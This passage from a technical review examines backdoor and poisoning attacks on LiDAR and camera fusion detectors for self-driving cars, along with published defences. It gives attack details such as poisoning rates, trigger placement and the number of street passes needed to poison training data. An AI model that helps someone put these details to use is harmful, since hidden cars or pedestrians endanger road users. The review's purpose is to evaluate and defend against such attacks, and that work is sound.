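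They trained on KITTI's 3,712 training samples, of which they poisoned 15%, and tested on cars from the 3,769 validation samples. They used only cars that KITTI rates as easy to detect and that a clean model could detect accurately. Their main experiment tried to shrink the boxes on three fusion models, and compared BadFusion with three earlier attacks designed for camera images:

| ASR for shrinking boxes | MVX-Net | Focals Conv-F | EPNet |
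|---|---|---|---|
| BadFusion | 95.28% | 90.54% | 92.44% |
| OptimizedTrigger | 49.49% | 5.45% | 95.45% |
| UntarOD | 46.74% | 7.89% | 92.03% |
| BadDet | 39.32% | 6.91% | 5.93% |

The earlier attacks almost never worked on Focals Conv-F. Their scores on MVX-Net are misleadingly high, because the poisoned models shrank boxes whether or not the trigger was present. These models' mAP on clean data fell to between 19% and 65%, compared with 93.75% for a benign model, so a developer would have noticed the drop.

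EPNet gave much less protection. The researchers attribute this to the way it blends features from neighbouring pixels around each LiDAR point, which lets more of the trigger through. OptimizedTrigger even did slightly better than BadFusion on this model, contrary to the paper's general claim that BadFusion outperforms existing attacks. (The text gives BadFusion 94.30% on EPNet, but in the table that number belongs to a version that also uses the LiDAR data to prepare the test images.)

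Fusion gave some protection against ordinary camera triggers, but only because it discarded most of the image. None of the models detected conflicts by comparing the camera and LiDAR inputs. A fusion method that uses more of the image may detect cars better but also be easier to attack through the camera.

The researchers tested disappearance only on MVX-Net. In the training labels, they moved boxes closer to the sensor or farther away rather than deleting them. When the training boxes had been moved closer, the detector lost the boxes of 94.74% of cars with the trigger, and its mAP on clean data was 92.86%. When they had been moved farther away, the figures were 89.93% and 87.35%.

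These success rates don't fit well with the mAP scores. Average precision can't be much higher than recall, so if only about 5% of the cars kept a box, mAP on images with the trigger should have been near 5%, but it was 19.03%. When the researchers varied the patch size in an appendix, the success rate for the same attack stayed between 91% and 96%, while mAP ranged from less than 1% to almost 45%. This may be because mAP includes low-confidence boxes that the researchers ignored when they counted disappearances. If so, some of the "missing" cars would reappear in a system with a lower confidence threshold.

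All of these tests were digital. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use a real sticker, but they never photographed one, so the tests didn't include changes in light, angle and distance. They also say that if the trigger is where the boxes of two cars overlap, the detector may shrink or lose the box of the wrong car, which could affect bystanders.

Adding noise to the images or compressing them barely helped. The attack's success rate at shrinking boxes on MVX-Net stayed close to 95%, probably because neither change alters a plain patch of colour much.

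The later *MOBA* paper, by Chaturvedi and colleagues, compared the two attacks on MVX-Net. In shrinking boxes on the outdoor recordings, it reported success rates of 95.91% for MOBA and 63.26% for BadFusion. This is not a fair test of BadFusion, because the researchers rebuilt it with MOBA's patch and inserted a trigger into the point clouds, which the original attack does not alter. If the test used 49 samples, like others in the paper, MOBA succeeded on 47 of them and BadFusion on 31. The gap in mAP was narrower because both attacks reduced it to a very low level, 4.80% for MOBA and 12.15% for BadFusion.

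### Information from other vehicles

Vehicles can also share perception data, so that one car learns about objects another car can see. They can share raw point clouds, the features their networks compute or finished bounding boxes, which *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) calls early, intermediate and late fusion, respectively. Sharing features is a compromise between accuracy and the amount of data to transmit.

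A second vehicle helps only if its own detector finds the car that the first one missed. Vehicles from one manufacturer may all run the same backdoored detector, and if their sensors all pick up the trigger, they may all miss the car. A vehicle of another make, or a roadside sensor with a model trained on different data, is a better check.

When vehicles share their final bounding boxes, one correct report can in principle reveal an object that another vehicle missed. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) notes that an attacker who sends false boxes has trouble removing an object if an honest vehicle still reports it. But the study's attacks on shared LiDAR points and features, which were evasion attacks rather than backdoors, succeeded more than 86% of the time.

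When vehicles share features, one vehicle's mistake can also spread to others. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) examined objects that one vehicle missed and others detected. When the vehicles combined their features, the others sometimes missed the object too, and generally found it again without the first vehicle's features. A backdoored vehicle that shares its features unaltered might have the same effect on nearby vehicles, although this study didn't test backdoors.

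MADE, one of many proposed methods for identifying participants who send bad data, looks for vehicles whose messages are inconsistent with the rest. In *Malicious Agent Detection for Robust Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception* (2023), its average precision under attack was 1.28% below that of an ideal defender on simulated data and 0.34% below on recordings from real roads. However, the attackers in these tests manipulated messages at the time of use rather than planting a backdoor during training.

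A backdoor in the receiving vehicle could undermine defences that compare data between vehicles. One such defence, ROBOSAC, is described in the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026). It combines data from random groups of vehicles and compares the results with what the receiving vehicle perceives by itself. If a backdoor makes that vehicle's own detector miss a car, vehicles that correctly report the car will seem to disagree with it, and ROBOSAC could reject them. A single missing car may be too small a difference to have this effect, but there appears to be no published test of this.

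Comparing messages over time, as *GCP* (2025) proposes, may not help much either. It works best when an attacker's messages change suddenly, but a backdoored detector can miss the same car in every scan while the trigger is in view.

Digital signatures show who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but they don't solve the problem. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) points out that an attacker may control the software of a vehicle entitled to take part, in which case the vehicle's signature would be valid.

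### BadMDA

BadMDA, presented at ACM Multimedia in 2025, uses shared perception to plant a backdoor. It exploits domain adaptation, in which a vehicle's model adapts to the features it receives from other vehicles. Models need this step because vehicles from different manufacturers run different networks, and *Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that one network's features can make another perform much worse. *Move What Matters* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still calls fast adaptation a fundamental challenge for vehicles that share perception.

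According to Parsons and Li, the BadMDA attacker is a participating vehicle that sends manipulated feature maps while the victim's model is adapting. The model learns a disappearance backdoor from these maps without the attacker altering any labels. Parsons and Li give no success rates, so their account doesn't show how well the attack works.

Planting a backdoor through poisoned data is plausible. *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data*, which isn't about driving, reports that poisoning the unlabelled data used to adapt a model can create backdoors that succeed at high rates while the model's accuracy on clean samples stays normal. It also proposes a defence, DiffAdapt, that works with existing adaptation methods.

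The attacker in BadMDA needs to know the victim's architecture and see some of its internal features. Parsons and Li think this is unrealistic for mainstream self-driving systems. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* assumes the opposite for vehicles that share perception, because every participant has to install the perception model and can inspect its own copy. This argument is strongest when all vehicles run the same model. But domain adaptation is mainly useful when they run different models, and a participant's own copy then reveals less about the victim's model.

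Defenders against BadMDA can exclude suspicious vehicles to block manipulated messages, but this doesn't remove a backdoor that the receiving model has already learned.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

The published LiDAR–camera tests cover a narrow range of designs. MVX-Net (2019), EPNet (2020) and Focals Conv-F (2022) all attach image features to LiDAR data point by point. Only MVX-Net has been tested with both a LiDAR trigger and a camera trigger.

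Many current models instead convert camera and LiDAR data into features on a shared overhead map, often called a bird's-eye view, before combining them. These models can keep image features even where the LiDAR returned no points. This might give the camera more influence when a trigger affects the LiDAR, but the EPNet results suggest it could also make camera triggers more effective. No one appears to have published a backdoor test on such a model.

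Some evidence comes from evasion attacks, but it doesn't settle the question. *SABER* (2025), a study of attacks on camera-based detectors, cites earlier findings that using overhead maps and several successive images generally makes detectors more robust to altered pixels and patches. It also cites attacks that targeted camera and LiDAR together by placing an object with a specially computed shape and texture on a vehicle. Robustness to an unfamiliar patch may not carry over to backdoors, because a backdoored model has learned its response to the trigger from many training examples.

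Radar might also reveal the missed object, since it measures radio reflections and a trigger chosen for its effect on laser light may barely affect them. But a model that combines radar with LiDAR and trains on data with the same boxes deleted could learn to disregard the radar, just as MVX-Net could learn to disregard the camera. A separate radar system avoids this problem, but many such systems filter out stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges. There seems to be no published test of radar against a LiDAR backdoor either.

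Separate detectors remain the most promising safeguard, but the argument for them is based on how training works rather than on measurements with these triggers. Part of the data needed for a test already exists in Chaturvedi and colleagues' outdoor recordings, which contain about 500 synchronised pairs of camera images and LiDAR scans of a vehicle with the real patch. Running an independently trained camera detector on those images would show how often it detects the vehicle when the backdoored LiDAR detector misses it.

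## How much do the success rates say about a car on the road?

A detector without the backdoor might have missed some of the same cars, so a high attack success rate doesn't show that the backdoor caused every miss. A self-driving car also doesn't act on a single scan, so its detector can miss a car in most scans without causing a collision. The published tests leave both problems largely unresolved, and they assume that the attacker can get altered data into the training set.

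### Objects that hide people from benign detectors

Evasion attacks can use objects to make a detector miss pedestrians without any poisoning. In *OBJVanish*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors without backdoors on pedestrians carrying everyday objects such as boxes and umbrellas. In three scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, the detectors found between 76% and 96% of ordinary pedestrians, but only 10% to 38% of those with combinations of objects.

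The researchers then searched for the combinations that detectors miss most often, using software that builds 3D models from written descriptions. The pedestrians they found escaped detection 88% of the time on average across the six detectors. Pedestrians built from randomly chosen descriptions escaped 71% of the time, so most of the effect didn't depend on the search. In a separate simulation, plain cubes covering part of the body hid pedestrians about 80% of the time.

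Li and colleagues also tested the attack outdoors on real people with real objects, and it succeeded 82% to 91% of the time with a 128-beam LiDAR. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector gave no box or one that barely overlapped the person. Their main outdoor results don't include a detection rate for people with empty hands, so it's unclear how many of these misses the objects caused. The version of *OBJVanish* at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, again identifies combinations of objects as the main factor.

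A car returns many more points than a pedestrian, so a bag on its roof should change its point cloud less. Still, these results make it unsafe to assume that a benign detector would find every car with a bulky object on it.

### The four-cell comparison

To measure what a backdoor adds, researchers need to test a benign and a backdoored detector on the same cars, with and without the trigger. This gives four miss rates, shown here with invented numbers:

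| Cars missed | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Benign detector | 5% | 20% |
| Backdoored detector | 6% | 92% |

The ASR is 92%, but the benign detector misses 20% of the same cars, so the backdoor accounts for 72 percentage points. The column without the trigger shows whether poisoning has also made the detector worse at finding ordinary cars. If the backdoored detector missed 60% of cars without the trigger, most of those 72 points would reflect a damaged detector rather than a response to the trigger.

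Gu and colleagues filled in all four cells for traffic signs in 2017. The three main studies with triggers in the point cloud don't:

| Study | Benign, no trigger | Benign, with trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Only the difference in recall from the backdoored detector | Not reported | Only the difference in recall from the benign detector | ASR |
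| Chaturvedi and colleagues, *MOBA* | Not in the main results | Not in the main results | mAP of about 90% | ASR and mAP |
| Parsons and Li | mAP of 63.6% | Not reported | mAP of 57.5% | Shares misclassified and vanished |

The missing tests would have taken little extra work, because the researchers only needed to run a benign detector on recordings they already had. Zhang and colleagues had a benign detector and 187 scans of the Honda with the bag on its roof. Chaturvedi and colleagues had recorded their vehicle both with and without the reflective patch.

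Other results in these studies give a rough lower limit for the backdoor's effect, because a detector with a weak or mismatched backdoor can stand in for a benign one. In the 2022 simulations, a detector trained with the medium ball missed 85% of the cars carrying it, while one trained with fake vehicles and the large ball missed 55%. Poisoning is unlikely to make a detector better at finding cars with objects on them, so a benign detector would probably miss no more than 55%. That would mean the backdoor accounts for at least 30 of the 85 percentage points, and perhaps for nearly all of them.

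The same reasoning gives at least 29 of 68 points for the cube and about 60 of 94 for the reflective patch on SECOND, where a detector with the rebuilt 2022 backdoor scored 34% on the same recordings. The patch estimate is for shrinking bounding boxes, though, so it is weak evidence of how many cars disappear.

Varying the poisoning rate provides a second check. If the object and the kind of car stay the same, any increase in misses as the rate rises must come from training. For the large ball, Zhang and colleagues reported an attack success rate above 50% at a poisoning rate of 2% and 92% at 14%. This is good evidence that their detector learned a backdoor, but it doesn't show how many cars the detector would have missed without poisoning.

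### What a random trigger did in the MIRAGE study

The missing benign test matters most for MIRAGE, the clean-label attack meant to make detectors report pedestrians and cyclists as cars. As a control, Parsons and Li replaced their optimised trigger in both training and testing with a ball of randomly placed points that had the same starting shape and number of points. Both detectors were poisoned, so the comparison shows what the optimisation added but not what the poisoning added.

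These are the averages for pedestrians and cyclists at a confidence threshold of 0.1:

| Detector and trigger | Reported as a car | Vanished | Total disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, random points | 42% | 58% | 100% |
| PointPillars, optimised trigger | 73% | 26% | 99% |
| SECOND, random points | 56.5% | 27.5% | 84% |
| SECOND, optimised trigger | 47.5% | 27% | 74.5% |

PointPillars failed to recognise practically every target with either the optimised trigger or random points. The kind of error differed, though, and random points made more than twice as many targets vanish as the optimised trigger did.

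On SECOND, the random points did better than the optimised trigger even at producing false cars, but only at the low threshold. When Parsons and Li raised the threshold to 0.5, the share of targets reported as cars fell to 8% with random points and 25.5% with the optimised trigger. They conclude that optimisation produces false cars with higher confidence, which is the aim of their attack.

For disappearance, the higher threshold gives the opposite result, because on PointPillars it mainly turns false cars into disappearances. If SECOND behaves the same way, about 76% of the targets would vanish with random points and 49% with the optimised trigger. The two detectors also had different poisoning rates and success criteria, so their rows in the table aren't directly comparable.

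Results at different poisoning rates add to the doubt about how much of this disruption comes from a backdoor. Parsons and Li varied the rate on PointPillars from 0.1%, about three scans, to 15%. The share of targets reported as cars depended on the rate, but the total share disrupted changed far less and exceeded 80% in most settings they tried. A backdoor should weaken as the number of poisoned scans approaches zero, so an effect that barely weakens looks more like evasion.

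But extra points alone don't fully explain the results. When the researchers spread the same number of points over a box with a car's proportions, the total disrupted was only 44%, compared with 97% for the ball at the same poisoning rate. The arrangement matters, but it could matter to a benign detector for the same reasons. The paper's opening illustration can't separate the effect of the poisoning from that of the trigger, because it compares a benign detector on unaltered scans with a poisoned detector on scans with the trigger.

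### From single scans to driving

If a detector missed a car in 90% of scans and the scans were independent, it would miss the car ten scans in a row only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Many LiDARs complete about ten scans per second, so the detector would usually report the car at least once within a second.

Successive scans aren't independent, though, because they show the same car from nearly the same distance and angle. A detector that misses the car in one scan is likely to miss it in the next. At the extreme, if all ten scans always gave the same result, the detector would miss the car in all of them 90% of the time. The true chance of missing it in all ten is probably between 35% and 90%, but it can't be calculated from the success rate per scan alone.

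The order of the misses also matters. In the 2022 road test with the luggage bag, a 96% success rate over 187 scans means the detector found the Honda in seven or eight of them. The car might have had time to stop if those detections came early in an approach, but not if they came at 5 metres. Zhang and colleagues report only the overall rate, pooled from approaches in several directions.

Driving software normally passes the detector's boxes to a tracker, which links boxes from successive scans and estimates how each object is moving. A tracker can keep tracking an object for a short time after the detector loses it. This helps if the detector found the car earlier, perhaps while something blocked the trigger from view, but the time has to be short or the tracker would keep reporting objects that have already left.

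A tracker can also worsen the attack's effect. Many trackers accept a new object only after several matching boxes, since a single box is often a false alarm. Suppose a tracker needs boxes in three successive scans, and the detector finds the car in 10% of scans independently. The chance of three detections in a row within ten scans is below 1%, so the tracker would nearly always discard the few correct boxes. If the detections came in runs, it would accept the car more often.

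Zhang and colleagues were aware of the problem in some form, since they cite "Fooling detection alone is not enough", a 2020 paper by Yunhan Jia and colleagues on attacking trackers. But their own tests go no further than the detector's output.

The faster a car is moving, the earlier it must detect an obstacle to avoid a crash. With half a second to react and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 62 metres from 100 km/h. The 2022 road tests began 30 metres from the target, so at 50 km/h the car would have to detect a parked car within the first 11 metres of the approach to avoid hitting it. At 100 km/h, it would have to start braking before it reached the tested range.

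The driving software may have other ways of detecting the car. Some systems check the raw points for anything solid in the vehicle's path, whatever the detector reports. The missed car's points are still in the cloud, so this check could find the car even if the detector has been trained to miss it. The check may have trouble with distant objects and with spray or exhaust, and a developer might give it less authority than the detector to avoid needless braking. But a test of the detector alone can't measure how many crashes such a check would prevent.

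None of the main LiDAR-trigger experiments included a tracker, a planner (the software that chooses the car's path and speed) or braking. Parsons and Li tested only separate scans, but they argue that a trigger attached to a person or bicycle would stay aligned with it from scan to scan, making long runs of misses more likely.

The evasion results in *OBJVanish* suggest that movement also affects the outcome. In real-world tests, the attack succeeded 82% to 91% of the time when the person walked towards the LiDAR and 72% to 83% when the person moved sideways, as someone crossing the road would. The vehicle with the LiDAR was stationary throughout, so these tests don't measure collisions either. A simulator such as CARLA could measure them by letting the detector's output control the brakes. Running the same approaches with a benign and a backdoored detector, each with and without the trigger,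 would fill the four cells with collisions instead of missed boxes.

### How realistic is the attacker's access?

The 2022 attack depends on contributors who label their own scans, but Zhang and colleagues name no company that works this way. Drawing accurate 3D boxes is slow, skilled work, so a company that receives scans from customers' cars might well prefer to label them itself or pay a contractor. In that case, an attacker who only supplies scans couldn't delete any boxes.

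Parsons and Li make a similar objection, but they too give no evidence for their claim that companies tightly control labelling. A dishonest employee or contractor could have access to the labels that an outside contributor lacks. Zhang and colleagues mention dishonest employees at firms that train models for others, but do not test this route.

The attacker in *MOBA* alters existing scans and labels in a public data set, then releases the altered version or gets it into an open benchmark. The victim must download that version instead of the original and must train on public data, but KITTI's licence allows only non-commercial use. A university group or a company's early research project is therefore a more likely victim than a detector already in use on public roads. The attack also altered 15% of the training scans, which is a lot to change in a data set that many people know well.

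MIRAGE would need the least access if its attacker only had to leave an object in the street. Whether this is practical depends on how many scans must include the object. At the study's 0.5% rate, a company with a million labelled scans would have to record it in 5,000 of them. Suppose one of the company's vehicles sees the object for ten seconds, and the company labels two scans per second, as in nuScenes. Each pass adds 20 labelled scans, so the attacker needs 250 passes.

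As with the 2022 attack, the study doesn't show whether the number of poisoned scans matters more than their share. If it does, the 16 in the experiment would take less than one pass.

All three studies describe hypothetical attackers, and none cites a case of someone planting a backdoor in a LiDAR detector used on real roads. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a missed car with luggage on its roof would look like an ordinary detection failure, and an investigator would have little reason to suspect the training data.

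## Why is a backdoored detector hard to find and repair?

Developers usually test a new detector on scans it wasn't trained on. A backdoored detector passes this test because the scans rarely contain the trigger. Other defences try to find or remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but researchers developed most of them for camera images or for classifiers that label one 3D object at a time. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested one defence against a LiDAR trigger, and the detector still missed about three-quarters of the cars carrying the trigger.

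### Why validation misses the backdoor

Validation runs the detector on labelled scans and reports an average score such as recall or mAP. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 cars in a test set happen to carry something on the roof that activates the backdoor. If the detector finds 95% of the other cars and none of these 20, its recall is 94.8% instead of 95%. Two training runs on identical data can differ by more than that, so the drop would not reveal the backdoor.

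The test can even favour the backdoored detector if the developer splits a poisoned collection into training and test scans. The test set then includes cars that have the trigger but no labelled box. Each one that a benign detector detects counts as a false alarm, while the backdoored detector misses them and so matches the labels. Test scans therefore need to come from a source the attacker couldn't have reached.

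Testing the detector separately on cars with roof loads would reveal more. When Zhang and colleagues changed the trigger's shape between training and testing, even the worst-matched pair of shapes made the detector miss 39% of the cars. Detectors trained with fake vehicles missed between 45% and 77%, depending on the shapes. In a test of 50 cars with roof loads, a benign detector would miss about 10 if its miss rate were 20%, while a detector that misses 39% would miss about 20. Chance would seldom produce such a gap. The developer wouldn't have to prove there was a backdoor, because a detector that misses 20 of 50 cars with roof loads needs fixing anyway.

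But this test covers only the objects the developer thinks of. A detector that passes could still have a backdoor that responds to a flat reflective patch or something a pedestrian carries.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. As *BEAGLE* (2023), a study of backdoor forensics, describes it, the defender takes a few clean images and searches for a single change that makes the model assign all of them to one class. For a candidate class *k*, the search can

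minimise, over the change *δ*: mean of *L*(*f*(*x* with *δ*), *k*) over clean images + *σ* · size(*δ*),

where *L* is the loss and *σ* sets the penalty for large changes. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, repeats the search for every class. It normally takes a large change to make a model label every traffic sign "speed limit", but a backdoored model may need only a small sticker. Neural Cleanse therefore flags a model if one class needs an exceptionally small change. The search can fail if it looks for the wrong kind of change, and *BEAGLE* warns that a method that works on one attack may not work on another.

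In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to 3D objects. The triggers in their earlier attacks depended mostly on position, so they searched for the closest location to a class's objects where adding one point would change most of the objects' labels. They needed a small set of clean samples but no training data or benign classifier.

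They also found that in some classifiers nobody had attacked, a single well-placed point changed the label of most objects in a class, often because two classes resembled each other. They call these intrinsic backdoors. To account for them, they combined the distance with two other measures, including whether the best position was the same for every object. By their figures, the combined score flags eight of nine backdoored classifiers and none of nine benign ones at the usual 5% significance level. Distance alone would have flagged seven backdoored classifiers and four benign ones.

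The search is harder with a LiDAR detector, partly because there are more possibilities to try. Xiang and colleagues worked with single objects aligned to a common centre, so a given position meant the same thing for all of them. In a street scan, the trigger's position is relative to a car that may be at any distance and angle. A trigger such as a luggage bag also returns many points. If it returns 100, each with three coordinates and an intensity, the search must adjust 400 numbers instead of three.

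The detector's grid also makes a backdoor hard to find, because most searches for one follow the gradient. When a point moves by a centimetre, it usually stays in the same cell, so PIXOR's input doesn't change until the point crosses into the next cell, and then the input changes abruptly. PointPillars also uses exact coordinates, so some gradient remains, but that gradient doesn't show what would happen if the point moved into the next cell. Parsons and Li list conversion to voxels or pillars and the removal of duplicate boxes among the steps that block gradients.

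A defender who has the detector's weights could search over cells instead of points. They could take gradient maps like the one Zhang and colleagues drew, average them over many cars, and look for a place where occupied cells consistently lower the score. But they would need the same maps from a benign detector for comparison.

Disappearance attacks also lack a target class. Neural Cleanse finds the suspicious class by comparing it with the others, but when a car vanishes, the only outcome is "no box". A defender can search for a trigger with background as the target, but many harmless things also hide objects from benign detectors, as the *OBJVanish* experiments with boxes and umbrellas showed. The search would therefore probably find a "trigger" in almost any detector, and the defender would have to work out whether it was unusually small or effective.

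Parsons and Li rule out inversion for MIRAGE because they think it requires a small, bounded input space and a trigger for each class. The first objection is too strong, because Xiang and colleagues succeeded with unbounded positions, at least on classifiers. The second applies more to disappearance attacks than to MIRAGE, which has a target class, "car".

### Django, ODSCAN and their successors

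Django and ODSCAN brought trigger inversion to camera detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes ODSCAN's results in a competition organised by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. ODSCAN narrows down the likely pairs of victim and target class, then searches for a polygon-shaped patch for each pair. It takes a few hundred seconds per model and correctly classified 94% of 594 detectors, of which 290 had backdoors, while earlier methods averaged 61%.

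ODSCAN's performance depends heavily on the kind of attack. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* tested it on attacks that affect every object in an image, and ODSCAN classified every model as benign. These attacks have no particular victim class, and their triggers aren't always the solid-coloured patches that ODSCAN looks for. More than tripling the number of search steps didn't help. A LiDAR attack that hides only cars would better fit ODSCAN's assumption of a particular victim class, but a coloured patch has no direct counterpart in a point cloud.

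The same study proposes an alternative, DistScan, which doesn't search for a trigger. DistScan runs the detector on clean images, counts its candidate predictions by class before duplicates are removed, and compares their shares with the shares of each class in the training data. The researchers found that poisoning shifts the predictions even when no trigger is present. They measure the shift between two sets of shares, *P* and *Q*, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

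JS = *H*(*M*) − ½ *H*(*P*) − ½ *H*(*Q*),

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and *H* is entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical.

For disappearance attacks, the researchers tested 18 backdoored and 18 benign models in each setting, using COCO and PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 classes:

| Models classified correctly | DistScan | Module comparison | ODSCAN |
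|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, PASCAL VOC | 100% | Not applicable | 50% |
| Faster-RCNN, PASCAL VOC | 100% | 89% | 50% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 97% | Not applicable | 50% |
| Faster-RCNN, COCO | 94% | 78% | 50% |

DistScan made only three mistakes in 144 classifications. This result is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the detection threshold that worked best on the tested models and kept only models whose backdoors worked very well. In further tests, which included attacks on single objects, they report an AUROC of 0.87 for DistScan and 0.58 for ODSCAN. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5.

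The middle column covers a method from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) that checks for disagreement between Faster-RCNN's two modules. It can't work on PIXOR, VoxelNet, SECOND or PointPillars, because they detect objects in a single stage. PointRCNN and PV-RCNN have two stages, so the method could conceivably be adapted to them.

DistScan could in principle work on single-stage LiDAR detectors, but the signal might be very weak. In the worked 1,100-car example, the trigger's weight had no effect on plain cars, so clean scans would show no shift. Real backdoors do affect clean data somewhat. Suppose cars make up 80% of the predictions, pedestrians 15% and cyclists 5%, and the backdoor removes 7% of the car predictions. The cars' share falls only to 79%, and the divergence is about 0.0001 out of a maximum of 0.69. Ordinary differences between training runs could easily hide that.

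### Checks while the detector is running

A run-time check examines each input for a trigger instead of judging the model as a whole. Chan and colleagues proposed one, Detector Cleanse, along with their attacks on camera detectors. It blends clean image features into a detected object and measures the entropy of the prediction. If the prediction hardly changes, a trigger may be controlling it. But the check has no prediction to measure when the attack has made the object vanish.

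Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, that Detector Cleanse requires detailed knowledge of the attack. Their method, TRACE, needs only the detector's final output. To find hidden objects, it inserts an easily recognised object, such as a stop sign, at many places in the image. The detector normally finds the sign anywhere, but with less confidence near a disappearance trigger. When the sign covers the trigger, the missing object can reappear.

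The researchers compared the two methods on BadDet's disappearance attack. Here the AUROC measures how well each method distinguishes images with the trigger from clean ones:

| Detector and images | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, COCO | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| DETR, COCO | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Faster-RCNN, COCO | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| YOLOv5, PASCAL VOC | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| DETR, PASCAL VOC | 0.83 | 0.64 |

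TRACE is consistently better, but it is slow. Its recommended settings of 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of inserted objects require about 80 extra detector runs per image. At the 62 scans per second that Lang and colleagues reported for PointPillars, those runs would take 1.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 18 metres. Newer hardware would shorten the delay.

False alarms are also a problem. A LiDAR that scans ten times per second produces 36,000 scans an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 360 false alarms an hour. These checks may be more useful on recorded scans after a drive, when there is more time and a person can review the alarms.

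TRACE would also need changes to work with LiDAR. It blends new backgrounds into photographs, but there is no obvious way to blend two point clouds. And an object inserted into a scan should block the laser from reaching whatever is behind it.

PointCRT works with point clouds, but only for classifiers. According to Ning and colleagues, it assumes that a trigger still works when the point cloud is damaged. As the damage increases, the classifier may begin to label a clean chair as a table, but it keeps giving a chair with a trigger the attacker's label. PointCRT treats this unusual consistency as a sign of a trigger.

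Parsons and Li point out that PointCRT needs clean reference samples and that its test is hard to adapt to a detector with many boxes. Adapting it to disappearance attacks is even harder because a benign detector also loses cars as their points become sparser. A car that has already vanished usually stays missing as points are removed, just as empty road stays empty, so consistent output isn't a useful sign of an attack. A change in output might be, since removing a few points from the trigger could make the car reappear. The driving software would need to account for that car even if an ordinary weakness of the detector had hidden it.

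Another option is to process every scan to damage any triggers. Random rotation can do this for 3D classifiers. Parsons and Li cite a survey in which rotation was on average the best simple defence for 3D detectors, but the survey tested evasion attacks, not backdoors. Rotating a whole street scan also leaves a trigger, such as a bag, in the same place on its car, which may be why success with classifiers doesn't carry over directly to detectors.

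Filters that remove stray points are unlikely to remove a bag, because it is a solid object with many neighbouring points. Stronger filtering would also remove points from distant pedestrians and cyclists, which return few points to begin with. Parsons and Li add that many learned filters were built for single objects with a few thousand points, whereas a driving scan has around 100,000.

*CloudFort* (2024) divides an object's point cloud into parts and combines several predictions, so that a trigger in one part has less influence. Parsons and Li note that this requires the model to make one decision about one object. To use it with a detector, the defender would first have to know where the missing car was.

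### Pruning and retraining on trusted data

A developer can try to remove the backdoor without finding the trigger. Pruning deletes parts of the network that are rarely active on clean data, because some of them may serve only the backdoor. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign network that responded only to the trigger. In a LiDAR detector, however, the features that respond to the trigger may have other uses, so deleting them could reduce accuracy on clean data.

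Fine-tuning instead continues training on a smaller set of trusted data. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, reports that fine-tuning has generally worked better than pruning but degrades more when there is little data. This weakness matters for LiDAR because trusted scans with accurate 3D boxes are expensive.

Whether fine-tuning weakens the backdoor also depends on the data. In the worked example, plain cars have no effect on the trigger's weight *w*, so the developer could fine-tune on a million of them without weakening the backdoor. A correctly labelled car with the trigger would push *w* up with a strength of 0.99. Real networks share features between tasks, so retraining on ordinary data can weaken a backdoor somewhat, as it did when Gu and colleagues retrained their network on Swedish signs. However, such retraining is not guaranteed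 to remove the backdoor.

In adversarial fine-tuning, the defender tries to create a substitute for the missing trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for camera detectors. The defender has only the backdoored detector and a small clean data set, and doesn't know whether the attack hides objects or changes their class.

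The method first looks for small pixel changes inside an object's box that make the detector fail. For disappearance, it minimises

softplus(*s*(max) − *τ*), where softplus(*z*) = ln(1 + e^*z*).

Here *s*(max) is the object's highest score for any class and *τ* is the threshold for reporting it. Minimising this expression lowers all the scores until the detector no longer reports the object. A similar expression covers misclassification, and the method gives more weight to whichever failure is easier to produce. Because the backdoor makes one kind of failure easy, the search should tend towards that kind.

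The detector then trains on the altered images with correct labels. Dunnett and colleagues add the term softplus(*τ* − *s*(true)) to the loss, where *s*(true) is the score for the correct class. The term shrinks as this score rises, so training restores the detection. They apply it only to predictions matched to the altered object, because the many other predictions could otherwise outweigh them.

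Dunnett and colleagues tested the method on three camera detectors, FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO. They report that it reduced attack success and preserved correct detections better than methods adapted from classifiers. However, small changes to pixel values are a poor model of a physical trigger such as a bag on a roof. A LiDAR version would have to add realistic groups of points, and the defender would face the same search problem as in trigger inversion.

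Some researchers know of only one earlier method for repairing a backdoored detector, designed for Faster-RCNN. *Towards Robust Object Detection* fits that description. Its method identifies the suspect module, resets its weights, and fine-tunes the whole detector on a small clean set. This avoids searching for a trigger, but the developer has to identify the right module, and most of the LiDAR detectors in the backdoor studies have no separate modules to compare.

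### Adding cars with objects on their roofs

Zhang and colleagues augmented the training data with correctly labelled vehicles carrying assorted roof objects, which cut the attack's success rate with the luggage bag from 94% to 77%. The share of cars that the detector found rose from 6% to 23%, but it still missed most of them.

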